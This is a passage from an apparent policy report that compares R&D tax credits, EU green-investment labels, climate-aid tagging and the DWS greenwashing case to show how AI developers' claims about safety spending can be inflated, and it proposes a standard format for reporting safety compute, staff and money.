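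The researchers used the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Small companies clustered at the 6% threshold, medium-sized ones at 4% and large ones at 3%, and no group clustered at another group's threshold. If the programme had had no effect, about as many companies would have been just above each threshold as just below it. Large foreign-owned companies, which had enjoyed other tax breaks before 2008, started to cluster at 3% only after they lost those breaks.

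Chen and colleagues estimated how much the programme raised reported R&D by fitting a smooth curve to companies far enough from the threshold to be unaffected, then using it to work out what the distribution near the threshold would have been without the programme. For 2011, they found that companies in the affected range reported more R&D as a result: 25% more for large companies, 17% for medium-sized ones and 10% for small ones.

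This doesn't show whether the research was real. But Chinese companies report R&D as part of their administrative expenses, so the easiest way to cheat is to relabel other administrative costs, such as office salaries or travel, as research. If companies do that, their other administrative costs should drop suddenly at the threshold. These costs did drop, by 0.8% of sales for large companies, about a quarter of the 3% they needed. The drop was 1.3% of sales for medium-sized companies and 1.4% for small ones. The researchers found no drop when they tested a group at the wrong threshold, and no sign that companies understated their sales to raise the percentage.

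The drop measures cheating only indirectly, because companies chose whether to join the programme and those that did may have differed from the others. Some may have cut their office costs to pay for research, or correctly moved research that they had been recording as administration. The researchers therefore modelled how companies weigh the tax saving against the cost of real research and the risk of punishment, and fitted the model to data on large companies. They estimate that an average of 24.2% of reported R&D was relabelled, ranging from 4.3% for a company at the 10th percentile to 42.3% for one at the 90th. The estimates changed little when the researchers assumed that a quarter of the drop in administrative costs was genuine.

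The 24.2% is the relabelled share of all the R&D these companies reported. Relabelling made up a much larger share of the increase. Take a large company with sales of 1,000 million yuan, which has to report 30 million of R&D. If 24.2% is relabelled, 7.3 million is false and 22.7 million is real. In the model, the median company that joined the programme increased its real R&D by 16.4%, so this one would have spent about 19.5 million without the tax cut. Its reported R&D rose by 10.5 million, and 7.3 million of that, about 70%, was relabelling.

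Companies relabelled spending even though they had to apply for the programme and undergo a special audit. They might have relabelled more without the audits. In the researchers' simulations, a credit like the American one is much cheaper than InnoCom for a given amount of extra research, as long as nobody relabels. But the credit applies to many more companies, so inspectors have less time for each, and relabelling becomes less risky. If companies relabel as much under the credit as they did under InnoCom, the credit costs the government more.

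### Mistaken and false claims in Britain

The UK also gives tax relief for R&D. The tax authority HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) puts the cost for that year at about £8.9 billion, before corrections to earlier years' estimates. For a long time HMRC didn't know how many claims were wrong. It then began checking a random sample of claims from small and medium-sized companies. According to the accountants' body ICAEW, this raised HMRC's estimate of error and fraud in 2020–21 from 3.6% of the money claimed to 16.7%, or £1.13 billion.

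The next year was similar. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) estimates error and fraud in 2021–22 at 17.6% of the £7.6 billion claimed. About half of the claims in the sample were at least partly wrong, and in 30% inspectors found no qualifying research at all. Some kinds of company did much worse than others:

| Claims by small and medium-sized companies, 2021–22 | Share of claimed value that was wrong |
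| --- | --- |
| All | 25% |
| First-time claimants | 64% |
| Companies that had claimed before | 21% |
| Companies with over £1 million of research spending | 12% |
| Manufacturers | 15% |
| Hotels and caterers | 91% |

Fewer than 10% of the cases showed signs of fraud, so most of the wrong claims seem to have been mistakes or carelessness. In one of HMRC's illustrative cases, an adviser suggests to a restaurant that developing recipes is research. The restaurant gets £4,000, pays the adviser £1,600 of it, and later has to repay the £4,000 with interest.

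It is hard to say which of these companies an AI developer would resemble. Like first-time claimants, developers would have no experience with a new standard for reporting safety spending. But they are large and can afford good accountants, and the error rate in the UK's separate scheme used mainly by larger companies was only 4.6%. Even errors of that size would matter if safety were a small share of a developer's spending.

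HMRC responded by raising the number of people who check R&D claims from about 100 to over 500. From August 2023, it also required companies to send information about the research with each claim and to name an officer responsible for it. Until then, about half of claimants had sent no extra information. In 2023–24 HMRC checked 17% of claims, up from 10% the year before, and 77% of its checks led to a correction. That figure is a poor guide to claims in general, because HMRC picks the ones that look risky.

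The errors seem to have fallen a lot. HMRC gives an illustrative estimate of 7.8% for 2023–24, and the accounting firm BDO reports an official estimate of 5.9%, or £481 million, for 2024–25. The government's auditor, the NAO, still qualified its opinion on HMRC's 2024–25 accounts because of error and fraud in these reliefs.

Better checking also burdens honest companies. The average check took 246 days, and in 2023–24 HMRC decided 475 complaints about its R&D work and upheld 207 of them. The number of claims fell by about a fifth between 2021–22 and 2022–23. The fall was concentrated among small claims and in sectors where HMRC expects little research, but some companies with genuine research may have stopped claiming too.

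### What carries over to safety spending

Written criteria are worth copying, particularly the OECD's practice of listing what is excluded next to what is included. So is its use of full-time equivalents to measure staff time, as long as companies keep records of that time. HMRC's experience suggests that criteria achieve little unless the company also has to describe each project and say who is responsible for the claim. It also suggests that auditors should randomly select some of the jobs they check. If they check only suspicious-looking jobs, they will miss relabelling that looks normal and won't know how much they have missed.

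The threshold test is also useful, but it needs some adjustment. A promise of "at least 10%" works much like a Chinese tax threshold, because a company at 9.9% has broken its word and a company at 10% has kept it. There are too few frontier developers to look for a cluster just above 10%, but a checker can watch what happens inside one company. Suppose a developer publishes these shares of its R&D compute:

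| | Safety research | Product testing | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarter before the pledge | 7% | 9% | 84% |
| Quarter after the pledge | 10.1% | 6% | 83.9% |

Suppose a company's safety research has just cleared the threshold, and its product testing has shrunk by almost the same amount. The company may really have moved chips from testing to safety research, just as some Chinese companies may really have cut their office costs. An auditor can find out by comparing the code of the new safety jobs with that of the old testing jobs. But outsiders will notice the pattern only if the company reports product testing separately. The Chinese study could detect it because companies' tax returns showed their other administrative costs.

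Auditors should look hardest at companies that barely pass. Chen and colleagues estimate that companies can overstate their R&D a little at low cost, but that the cost rises steeply as they relabel more. If the pledge is 10%, a developer at 9% can reach it by relabelling a few projects as safety research, while a developer at 2% would have to relabel so much other work that it made up most of the reported total, and somebody would probably notice.

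Other parts of R&D accounting transfer less well. The OECD wrote its manual for measurement, and its criteria work in surveys partly because companies have little reason to exaggerate. Statistical offices keep each company's answers confidential and publish only totals, so the answers don't affect the company's reputation. A developer benefits from its safety share only if people see it, and a high share can impress customers, recruits and politicians. We should therefore expect developers to behave more like companies claiming a tax credit than those answering a survey.

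Tax authorities also have powers that the checker of a voluntary pledge lacks. A developer that disagrees with an outside checker can stop answering its questions, but HMRC can demand records, take back money and impose penalties. A company that disagrees with HMRC can go to an independent tribunal. In 2023–24, 89% of the checks that HMRC settled ended in agreement, perhaps partly because both sides knew that the dispute could otherwise go to a tribunal.

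The biggest difference between R&D and safety work is that safety work has no settled definition. The OECD has had decades to refine its definition of R&D, and it says its guidance on business surveys, *Implementing the OECD Frascati Manual*, is still voluntary and meant to encourage more testing. HMRC's inspectors could reject 30% of the sampled claims outright because the law defined research. A checker who rejected a developer's claim that preference training was safety work would have no such law to cite, and would have to rely on whatever definition the developer had published before reporting the figure.

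## What green investment labels teach about inflated claims

The European Union had much less time to define green investment than statisticians had to define research, because fund managers were already selling products as green and buyers couldn't tell what the word meant. Its classification, the EU Taxonomy, has been in force since 2020. Large companies use it to report how much of their spending is green, so they have to decide which spending counts, just as an AI developer does when it reports the share of its resources that goes to safety.

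### How the EU Taxonomy counts spending

A company first works out which of its activities are eligible, meaning that the EU's rules describe them at all. Running a fleet of cars is eligible, however dirty the cars are. An eligible activity is also aligned if it passes the four tests in Better Regulation's *Article 3 Criteria for environmentally sustainable economic activities*, a copy of the EU text:

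1. It contributes substantially to at least one of six environmental objectives, such as limiting climate change or reducing pollution.
2. It does no significant harm to any of the six.
3. The company respects minimum safeguards, which cover things like human rights.
4. It meets the technical screening criteria, which are detailed requirements for each activity.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2178* (2021) sets the rules for the calculation. A company divides its green capital spending by everything it added to its assets that year, before depreciation. Three kinds of spending count as green: spending on aligned activities, spending under a plan to expand such activities or bring others up to standard, and some individual purchases, such as energy-saving equipment for an ordinary office.

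EVS, a Belgian company that makes equipment for broadcasting live video, reported that 16.5% of its capital spending in 2023 went on buildings, 12.0% on vehicles and 0.6% on charging stations. All of this spending was eligible, though it had little to do with video. To be aligned, a car at that time had to emit less than 50 grams of CO2 per kilometre, and an older building needed a top energy rating or a place among the most efficient 15% of its country's buildings. The table shows what EVS could have reported as aligned if half of the building spending and a third of the vehicle spending had met all the criteria (both fractions are invented).

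| Spending | Eligible | Assumed to pass | Aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buildings | 16.5% | Half | 8.25% |
| Vehicles | 12.0% | A third | 4.0% |
| Charging stations | 0.6% | All | 0.6% |
| **Total** | **29.1%** | | **12.85%** |

A company that advertised only its eligible share would look more than twice as green as it was. The aligned share also depends on paperwork. The criteria for cars covered tyre noise as well as emissions, and a company can report an activity as aligned only if it can show that it meets every criterion. If EVS had lost the paperwork for its tyres, its aligned share would have dropped to 8.85%, even though its electric cars were the same.

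Spending under a multi-year plan counts before there is any result. Suppose a steelmaker invests €100 million a year, €40 million of it in converting a furnace that will meet the criteria only in year five. It can report 40% as aligned from the first year if its management has approved the plan and the company has published the main details. The conversion must normally take no more than five years, or ten if the company can justify it. If the plan stops meeting these conditions in year four, the company must correct its published figures, in this case to zero.

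If the EU changes the criteria before the plan is finished, the company can update the plan and restart the five years, which weakens the limit. A 2024 plan updated in 2028 could run until 2033, with the spending counted as green throughout.

A similar rule would have helped with OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which could be read as leaving most of the compute until the fourth year. To get credit for that later compute in the first year, OpenAI would have had to publish a schedule, and withdraw the claim if it abandoned the schedule.

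### Why the EU loosened the rules

Companies complained that all this was too much work, and in July 2025 the Commission adopted a simpler version. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/73* (2026) gives the reasons. The Commission removed a criterion that required companies to check their products for a very large number of hazardous substances, even though suppliers had no legal duty to say whether some of those substances were present. It also shortened the reporting forms and relaxed the rules for operating costs, which it considered less informative than turnover or capital spending.

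The most important change is probably that a company no longer has to assess activities that together make up less than 10% of its capital spending. EVS could have skipped its charging stations, but not its vehicles. The Commission worried that companies would drop such activities from the total or hide harmful ones among them, so companies must report the unassessed amount separately and name the sectors it belongs to. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the changes took effect on 28 January 2026, and companies could use either the old or the new rules for their 2025 figures if they said which they used.

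A second reform cut the number of companies that must report. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* summarises a directive, in force since March 2026, that limits compulsory sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. The stated aim was to make EU businesses more competitive. CMS's *Final adoption of Omnibus I Directive simplifying CSRD and CSDDD* notes that the same limits apply to the Taxonomy. EVS is too small to be covered.

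In November 2026 the Commission also adopted new screening criteria. It said they would be clearer, drop duplicate requirements and reflect newer laws and technology, according to The Brussels Times' *EU taxonomy overhaul clears €1.2 trillion in green investments for scrutiny* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to examine the criteria. They are due to apply from 2028, according to Kommersant's *Еврокомиссия упростила критерии таксономии ЕС* (2026).

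Companies have put €1.2 trillion of capital spending into aligned activities since 2021. The Commission also says that the aligned amounts rose significantly between the first and second years of reporting. Some of that rise may be new investment and some may come from companies getting better at the paperwork, but the totals don't show how much of each.

The 10% threshold would be a bad rule to copy. Anthropic said safety research made up 6% of its R&D compute, so a similar developer could leave its whole safety programme unassessed under such a rule.

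### Tagging aid with the Rio markers

Donor governments use a much simpler system for aid. Since 1998 the OECD, which collects data on their projects, has asked them to score each one using tags called the Rio markers. For a goal such as adapting to climate change, a project scores 2 if the goal is "principal", meaning that the donor wouldn't have funded the project, or designed it that way, without that goal. It scores 1 if the goal is "significant" but wasn't the main reason for the project, and 0 if the project doesn't target the goal.

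The score applies to the whole project, so donors can overstate their spending on climate when they convert scores into money. Suppose a government spends $100 million on a road, including $10 million for bigger drains and raised sections to cope with floods. The project scores 1 for adaptation, which means "significant". A donor that counts "significant" projects in full would report $100 million of climate aid. The European Commission counts 40% of the cost of such projects, so it would report $40 million. The OECD warns that it didn't design the markers to give exact amounts, but governments have used them to report progress on their financial promises.

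Outsiders can check the tags because the OECD publishes a description of each project. In *Climate Adaptation Finance: Fact or Fiction?* (2021), the aid charity CARE examined 112 projects in six countries, which made up 13% of the adaptation finance donors reported for 2013 to 2017. It concluded that donors had overstated the adaptation finance by $2.6 billion, or 42%. The projects included a bridge in Vietnam and the rebuilding of houses after an earthquake in Nepal.

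The 42% shouldn't be applied to all climate aid, since CARE didn't choose the six countries at random. CARE also campaigns for more adaptation funding, so it has an interest in finding a shortfall, just as donors have an interest in hiding one. But a gap that large would be hard to explain by differences of opinion over a few projects. An earlier paper, Axel and Katharina Michaelowa's *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (2011), compared donors' tags with project descriptions and linked the errors to politics in the donor countries. That link suggests a motive, because carelessness alone wouldn't explain it.

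### The dispute over "new and additional"

Even perfect tags wouldn't show whether climate finance was extra, because rich countries never agreed on what it should be additional to. In the UN climate convention of 1992, they agreed to provide "new and additional" money, and they used similar words in 2009 when they promised $100 billion a year by 2020.

Suppose a country with a national income of $2,000 billion raises its total aid from $10 billion to $11 billion, and the climate aid within that total from $1 billion to $3 billion. How much of the climate aid is additional?

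- Compared with last year's climate aid, $2 billion.
- Compared with last year's total aid, at most $1 billion. The other $1 billion of the increase came out of something else, perhaps schools or clinics.
- Compared with the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income as aid, nothing, because the country would have to give $14 billion before any of its aid went beyond that promise.

Donors tend to prefer the first kind of baseline and poorer countries the last. CARE used the 0.7% target as its baseline in *Seeing Double* (2023) and found that only 7% of the public climate finance that rich countries reported for 2011 to 2020 was additional. A donor could reply that it never promised to meet the 0.7% target first. Neither side can prove the other wrong, because the promise didn't include a baseline. Developers that promise "additional" safety spending could easily avoid this dispute by stating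 last year's spending in the pledge as the baseline.

### DWS and its €459 billion

DWS, a German fund manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, is one of the best-documented cases of greenwashing, which means making a product or company look greener than it is. In its 2020 annual report, published in March 2021, DWS said that €459 billion of its assets, more than half, had gone through "ESG integration", in which it graded companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria so that fund managers could take the risks into account.

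A month before the report came out, an internal assessment found that "only a small fraction of the investment platform applies ESG integration". The Wall Street Journal saw this document and others, and Fox Business carried its account as *Fired executive says Deutsche Bank’s DWS overstated sustainable-investing efforts*. The executive, Desiree Fixler, had joined as head of sustainability in the summer of 2020. She said she had objected to the draft report, including the amount of assets under ESG integration, and that DWS ignored her changes. DWS fired her the day before the report was published.

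Fixler had noticed problems with the grades themselves. Wirecard, a German payments company, still had the second-highest score for business ethics in June 2020, the month it admitted that more than $2 billion of its cash didn't exist. DWS replied that the score came from standard outside data. It also said that an outside firm had found no substance in Fixler's complaint, that her office hadn't made enough progress, and that KPMG had audited the annual report.

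*In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023) describes what the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found when it investigated DWS's US arm. The company had published a policy on its website requiring analysts to consider ESG risks, but some senior portfolio managers had never heard of it or weren't sure it applied to them. For a time, the team responsible for ESG integration was one person in Frankfurt. The template for research notes didn't require analysts to record which ESG factors they had considered, so when a note mentioned none, supervisors couldn't tell whether the analyst had considered any.

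In late 2020 DWS checked a sample of notes written that year. About 54% of the notes on shares mentioned ESG criteria, as did 21% of those on bonds and similar investments. DWS left the policy on its website. It also left up a paid magazine interview in which an executive said that "every" investment team used its ESG rating tool. The company's reviewers had changed "every" to "most" before publication, but the interview ran without the change.

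The US arm agreed to pay $19 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023) gives a higher total because it includes $6 million from a separate case about money laundering controls. DWS's *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements* stressed that the SEC had found no misstatements in the company's financial disclosures. It added that the SEC had found only that the company lacked the processes to show that staff considered ESG factors consistently, not that they failed to consider them.

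DWS is right about that, and it makes the case more useful for AI pledges. The SEC never worked out how much of the money went through ESG integration. It could act because the company had made a claim without a reliable way of knowing whether it was true, and the law required only negligence, not intent to deceive. A regulator with similar powers could act against an AI developer that announced a 20% safety share and kept no job logs, without calculating the real share.

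In Germany, about 50 officials searched the offices of DWS and Deutsche Bank in May 2022 (Hetzner, 2022). DWS's chief executive stepped down soon afterwards. Prosecutors searched again in 2024, and in April 2025 DWS accepted a €25 million fine, according to Claims Journal's *Deutsche Bank's DWS Pays $27M in German Greenwashing Case* (2025). The prosecutors found that DWS's claims to be an ESG "leader" and to have ESG in its "DNA" didn't match reality. ESG Dive reports that the offence was "negligent infringement". DWS admitted that its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant".

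Greenpeace called this the highest German penalty of its kind, according to Courthouse News' *Deutsche Bank asset manager DWS fined $27 million for 'greenwashing'* (2025). The penalties were still small for a company of DWS's size. Its US arm managed about $70 billion in mutual funds and individual accounts at the end of 2021, excluding its dedicated ESG funds. A manager charging 0.5% a year on that much money would earn $19 million in about 20 days. The fall in DWS's share price and the loss of its chief executive probably worried other companies more than the fines did.

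### What the remedies achieved

In all these systems, whoever benefits from a label also applies it. The EU kept self-assessment but set the criteria in law and made companies explain how they had applied them. That makes a false claim easier to expose, but applying the criteria took so much work that the EU has now exempted many companies. For funds, the EU's markets authority issued rules in 2024 on which ones may have "ESG" or "sustainable" in their names, and many funds changed their names in response. This made the labels more accurate, unlike when companies relabelled office costs as research, but it didn't necessarily make any portfolio greener.

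For mixed projects, the usual remedy is to count only part of the money. A fixed discount like the 40% is easy to apply but wrong for nearly every project. In the road example, it still overstates the spending on flood protection fourfold. Development banks instead try to count only the components that address climate change, which is better in principle. But CARE concluded that the World Bank, which uses this method, had overstated its adaptation finance by more than $800 million, so somebody has to check how the bank divides up its projects. A developer that counts a quarter of its preference training as safety work needs the same check.

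DWS stopped using its vague "ESG integrated" label and began counting only products that met published conditions. Under a later version of those conditions, it had €115 billion of ESG assets at the end of 2021, a quarter of the €459 billion it had claimed a year earlier. The two figures measure different things, so the difference between them isn't the size of the exaggeration. In a note to its 2021 results, DWS (2022) said it had changed the conditions in the second half of the year, only months after introducing them. The Taxonomy requires a company that changes its calculation to explain why and recalculate the earlier figures, which seems the best protection against shifting definitions.

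The missing audit is harder to excuse because DWS had the results of its sample before it published the €459 billion figure, and anyone who had asked for them would have seen the problem. KPMG's audit didn't prevent the claim, and the German fine came more than four years after the annual report. In September 2021 DWS added a compulsory ESG section to its research notes, and it later clarified which supervisors had to check them. The SEC gave the company credit for these steps but didn't report a new sample, so it is unclear how much the steps changed what analysts did.

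### Where AI safety is different

The comparison with AI safety works best for claims about process. "We considered ESG risks in every decision" and "a fifth of our compute went to safety" both describe what a company did internally, which an outsider can't confirm from the product. AI developers can more easily support such claims because they can log every computing job, while the asset manager DWS couldn't know whether an analyst had thought about pollution.

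The comparison is weaker for re-coding. CARE could re-code donors' projects because donors publish a description of each one. Outsiders cannot see a list of a developer's computing jobs. A developer would have to publish at least short descriptions of its larger safety projects, perhaps in a standard safety report, before anyone could repeat CARE's exercise.

The biggest difference is that green categories can often rest on a physical measurement, while safety research has no agreed measure of output. People who disagree about climate policy can still agree on whether a car emits less than 50 grams of CO2 per kilometre. The Taxonomy's criteria for cars and buildings rest on measurements like this, though some green categories, such as ESG integration, did not. There is no comparable unit for how much an interpretability project has reduced the chance that a model deceives people.

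The lack of a measurement also makes mistakes harder to find later. If a company labels a converted furnace green and it still emits as much as before, anyone with the emissions data can show that the label was wrong. If a developer uses a million GPU-hours trying to detect deception and learns nothing, the project may have been honest research that failed, or capabilities work labeled as safety research. The checker can't tell which from the result and has to go back to the code and the job logs.

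## Designing a standard report of safety resources

AI developers have no standard form for reporting their safety resources, so readers can't tell whether two developers' figures measure the same thing.

Letting companies describe their practices in their own words can produce inconsistent reports. Under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which began in February 2025, developers describe how they follow an international code of conduct with 11 actions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the first 20 organisations to respond. Hersey (2025) reported in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* that the answers varied widely, partly because the reporting tool had little structure.

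### Eight entries

To compare a report with a pledge, a checker needs to know:

1. The resource, in a unit that people can add up, such as GPU-hours on a common chip, full-time equivalents or dollars paid out.
2. The base, as an amount. With a percentage alone, nobody can tell whether safety grew or the base shrank.
3. The period, with its first and last day.
4. The definition of safety work, with a list of what it excludes.
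5. The method, including who classified the work and how they treated jobs that served both safety and capabilities.
6. The likely error, including any hours that nobody could account for.
7. Changes to the definition since the last report, with the earlier figures recalculated.
8. A random sample of projects, because a company that picks its own examples will pick good ones.

### What people have proposed

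Dean and Larsen's proposal comes closest to this list. They suggest that developers publish their compute allocation, perhaps every two weeks, with the method, the ratios for converting chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. Each report would also describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, which the company would draw at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

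Sampling projects in proportion to the compute they used makes it hard to hide one huge mislabelled job. Suppose 99 small, correctly labelled projects use half of the compute hours and one mislabelled training run uses the other half. A sample of 30 would include the training run only 30% of the time if every project had the same chance of being drawn, but almost certainly would if the chance were proportional to compute.

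A company that wanted to cheat would do better to spread the mislabelling over many small jobs. A sample of 30 would miss all of those jobs about 4% of the time if they made up 10% of the hours, and 21% of the time if they made up 5%. Some would almost certainly turn up over 26 reports a year, but a reader would still have to recognise them from the company's short descriptions. A sample of non-capabilities projects also can't reveal safety research that the company wrongly counted as capabilities work.

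Dean and Larsen want to slow down AI development, so their report needs some changes before anyone can use it to check a safety pledge. They combine safety research with other harmless R&D, so it needs a separate line. The report also needs a rule for recalculating old figures and a smaller error. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, it is small next to the 64% that goes to capabilities R&D in their example, but larger than the 4% that goes to all other R&D, including safety research.

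A yearly pledge probably doesn't require reports every two weeks. A quarterly report would be enough if it included figures for each two-week period. Readers could then see whether safety teams got their chips steadily or only when no other team wanted them.

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three measurements and published its own results. Only one, the allocation of compute, is about resources. The other two cover how much of the company's R&D its AI does and how well the company oversees its AI agents. According to Wheatley, Anthropic described its methods in detail so that other developers could measure the same things.

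The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants developers to publish much more about how they automate research. Among other things, it wants them to report changes in R&D staff and how they divide compute between pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text), reinforcement learning, other R&D and serving customers. This breakdown has no line for safety research, so outsiders couldn't use it to check a safety pledge even if a company published every number.

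*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) probably has the most specific proposal for reporting staff and money. It proposes that companies report how many researchers each team has, leaving out people who build products or work in business or legal roles. Personnel departments already have most of this data. Companies could measure time better with software that categorizes what researchers do on their screens, although staff may object to the loss of privacy.

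Chan and colleagues also suggest reporting the "capital share", meaning compute as a percentage of R&D spending. They want it because a rising capital share could be a sign that AI is replacing researchers. But it also lets a reader combine two safety shares into one. Suppose a company gives safety 6% of its R&D compute and 15% of its researchers, and compute makes up 75% of its R&D spending, with salaries making up the rest:

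> 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 15% = 8.25% of R&D spending

This assumes that safety researchers earn as much as their colleagues and use chips that cost as much per unit of computing.

### Where to publish it

A company could publish the same report through several channels, with quite different consequences if it turned out to be false.

| Channel | What the rules require today | Resources | If a statement is false |
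| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary post | Nothing | Whatever the company chooses | Regulators or investors can act in some cases |
| Framework under California's SB 53 | A public description of how the company manages catastrophic risks | No amounts | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Documents under the EU's code of practice | A safety framework and a report on each model, mainly for the EU's AI Office | A promise of appropriate resources, but no amounts | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
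| American securities filings | Accounts, and facts that matter to investors | Total R&D spending, with no separate line for safety | Lawsuits by investors and penalties from the SEC |

A voluntary post is the quickest way to start, and Anthropic used one for its July figures. It carries some legal risk because American law forbids companies from deceiving consumers. Investors can also sue a listed company over a misleading post, but they must show intent or recklessness. The company doesn't have to publish again if the next figure is embarrassing.

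SB 53 applies to the largest frontier developers but doesn't require a breakdown of resources, and IFP notes that American law requires hardly any public disclosure of that kind. But a developer can include more in its framework than the law requires. SB 53 penalises a company that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, so a pledge in the framework would become enforceable. The company could still drop the pledge by publishing a revised framework with its reasons. The law also makes an exception for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

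The penalty is small for companies of this size. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

Dean and Larsen would start with the SB 53 framework. But the framework is a policy document that a company reviews once a year, so figures reported every two weeks fit awkwardly into it. It would be simpler to put the pledge, the definition and a duty to report in the framework, and the figures in a separate report.

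Companies also have some choice about which of their promises the law can enforce. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers a dispute about the "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic wrote to supplement its main safety policy. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, called the newer document weaker and complained that it contains nothing binding on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. If a company put a compute pledge only in its main policy, SB 53's penalties might not apply to that pledge.

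The EU code is the only one of the four channels with a rule about safety resources. Signatories promise that their management will oversee whether the people managing severe risks have appropriate staff, money, information and compute. As with the Seoul promise, nobody has said how much is appropriate. The AI Office can ask for more detail, and a company that gives it false information risks a fine. For Anthropic, the fine could reach about $2 billion, which is 3% of a year's turnover at its revenue in that quarter. But the full documents go to the AI Office and the public gets at most a summary, so outsiders would have to rely on the office to check the pledge.

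Securities filings have the strictest rules on accuracy. People who buy shares in an American public offering can sue over a false statement in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But the false statement has to be material, which means that a reasonable investor would care about it. A company could argue that investors don't care whether safety gets 4% or 6% of its R&D compute. That argument would be harder for Anthropic to make, because it presents itself in its registration statement as a public benefit corporation whose purpose is the responsible development of AI.

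Anthropic's filing probably doesn't separate safety from other research spending. Accounting rules require only a total for R&D. Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from his close reading include the company's cash, profits and compute commitments, but no figure for safety. The sentence Gan quotes about planning compute "on a total basis" also suggests there is no separate figure for safety.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing downplays how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice for safety. That would make sense, because investors see safety spending as a cost. A company may want to report a high safety share in a blog post and a low one in a prospectus, so it should have to use the same figure in both.

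Delaware law requires public benefit corporations to report to their stockholders at least every two years on how well they have served their stated purpose, including facts that measure their success. Safety resources would fit well in this report, although the law doesn't require companies to publish it or have anyone check it.

Dean and Larsen disagree with IFP about whether the law should require any of this. Dean and Larsen want companies to report the figures through a channel where they are liable for false ones, because a chief executive who could be punished for a false number will make sure somebody checks it. IFP wants companies to publish the information voluntarily and would reserve legal mandates for areas such as risk management and incidents. A law could also punish false reports without requiring anyone to report, but then a company that published its figures would take a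 risk that a silent competitor avoided. If most developers stayed silent for that reason, Dean and Larsen would have the better case.

### A one-page example

Suppose a developer promised in 2026 to use at least 8% of its R&D compute for safety research in each year from 2027 to 2029. Its second quarterly report might look like this (all hours are in H100-equivalents):

| Entry | Second quarter of 2027 |
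| --- | --- |
| Period | 1 April to 30 June 2027, published on 29 August |
| Base | 600 million GPU-hours of R&D compute |
| Other compute | Customers 310 million, misuse classifiers 30 million, idle 56 million, unexplained 4 million |
| Safety research | 54 million GPU-hours, or 9.0% of the base |
| What counts | Research mainly intended to make AI systems less dangerous, and dangerous-capability tests before release |
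| What doesn't count | Preference training, running misuse classifiers, information security |
| Method | An AI classifier sorted all jobs by their code and stated purpose. If a job served two purposes, we counted only the extra hours that safety required. |
| Likely error | 8.3% to 9.7%, from a manual check of 7,000 GPU-hours drawn at random |
| Change of definition | Since 1 April we have counted dangerous-capability tests before release. See the recalculated figures below. |
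| Staff | 66 full-time equivalents out of 550 researchers (12%) |
| Money | $3 million paid to outside researchers |
| Sample | Descriptions of 30 safety projects, drawn in proportion to compute |
| Withheld | How we divide the other R&D compute, because competitors could use it |

The recalculated figures, in millions of GPU-hours, are:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R&D compute | 560 | 600 |
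| Safety research, original definition | 40 (7.1%) | 42 (7.0%) |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 12 | 12 |
| Safety research, new definition | 52 (9.3%) | 54 (9.0%) |

Safety's share fell slightly under either definition, but a reader who compared the 7.1% in the first report with the 9.0% in the second would think it had risen by a quarter.

The change also affects the pledge. With the tests included, the company is comfortably above 8%. Under the original definition, safety research has used 82 million of the company's 1,160 million R&D GPU-hours so far, or 7.1%. The company hasn't broken the pledge yet, because the pledge covers the whole year. If it uses 1,300 million GPU-hours for R&D in the second half, it will need to use about 8.8% of them for safety research to reach 8% for the year. The company may have good reasons to count the tests from now on, but it should report progress under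 the original definition until the pledge ends.

### Trade secrets

Companies worry that disclosure would help their competitors, and Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions from METR's assessment. A jump in R&D compute could reveal that a company has started a large training run, and a description of a safety project could reveal how its newest model works.

A report can leave out how a company divides its capabilities R&D between, say, pre-training and reinforcement learning, because that information is sensitive and a checker doesn't need it. The categories can therefore be coarse, but the numbers need to be precise. If companies rounded to the nearest 5%, safety shares of 7.6% and 12.4% would both appear as 10%.

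Delay helps too. If a training run began on 1 April in the example, competitors would first see evidence of it at the end of August. A company that wants to hide its total compute could set its first-quarter R&D compute to 100 and report everything relative to that. In the example, R&D compute would then go from 100 to 107 and safety research, under the original definition, from 7.1 to 7.5. Readers could check safety's share of R&D compute and the growth in both without learning how many chips the company has.

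Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect figures on compute and the capital share confidentially and perhaps publish them only for the whole industry. Industry-wide figures protect secrets well, but they don't show whether a particular company kept its promise. If five companies of equal size devoted an average of 6% of their resources to safety, each might have devoted 6%, or one might have devoted 18% and the others 3% each.

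When a company withholds something, it should list what it withheld so that readers can judge whether the gaps matter for the pledge. For example, METR's assessment of Anthropic included a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

On secrecy, IFP argues that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already know the industry's general technical facts, so publishing them would change little. Facts about one company's automation of research are more sensitive, but IFP thinks the public interest is large enough to justify publishing them, except for some breakthroughs that foreign competitors don't know about. It also points out that OpenAI published the design and training method of GPT-3 in 2020.

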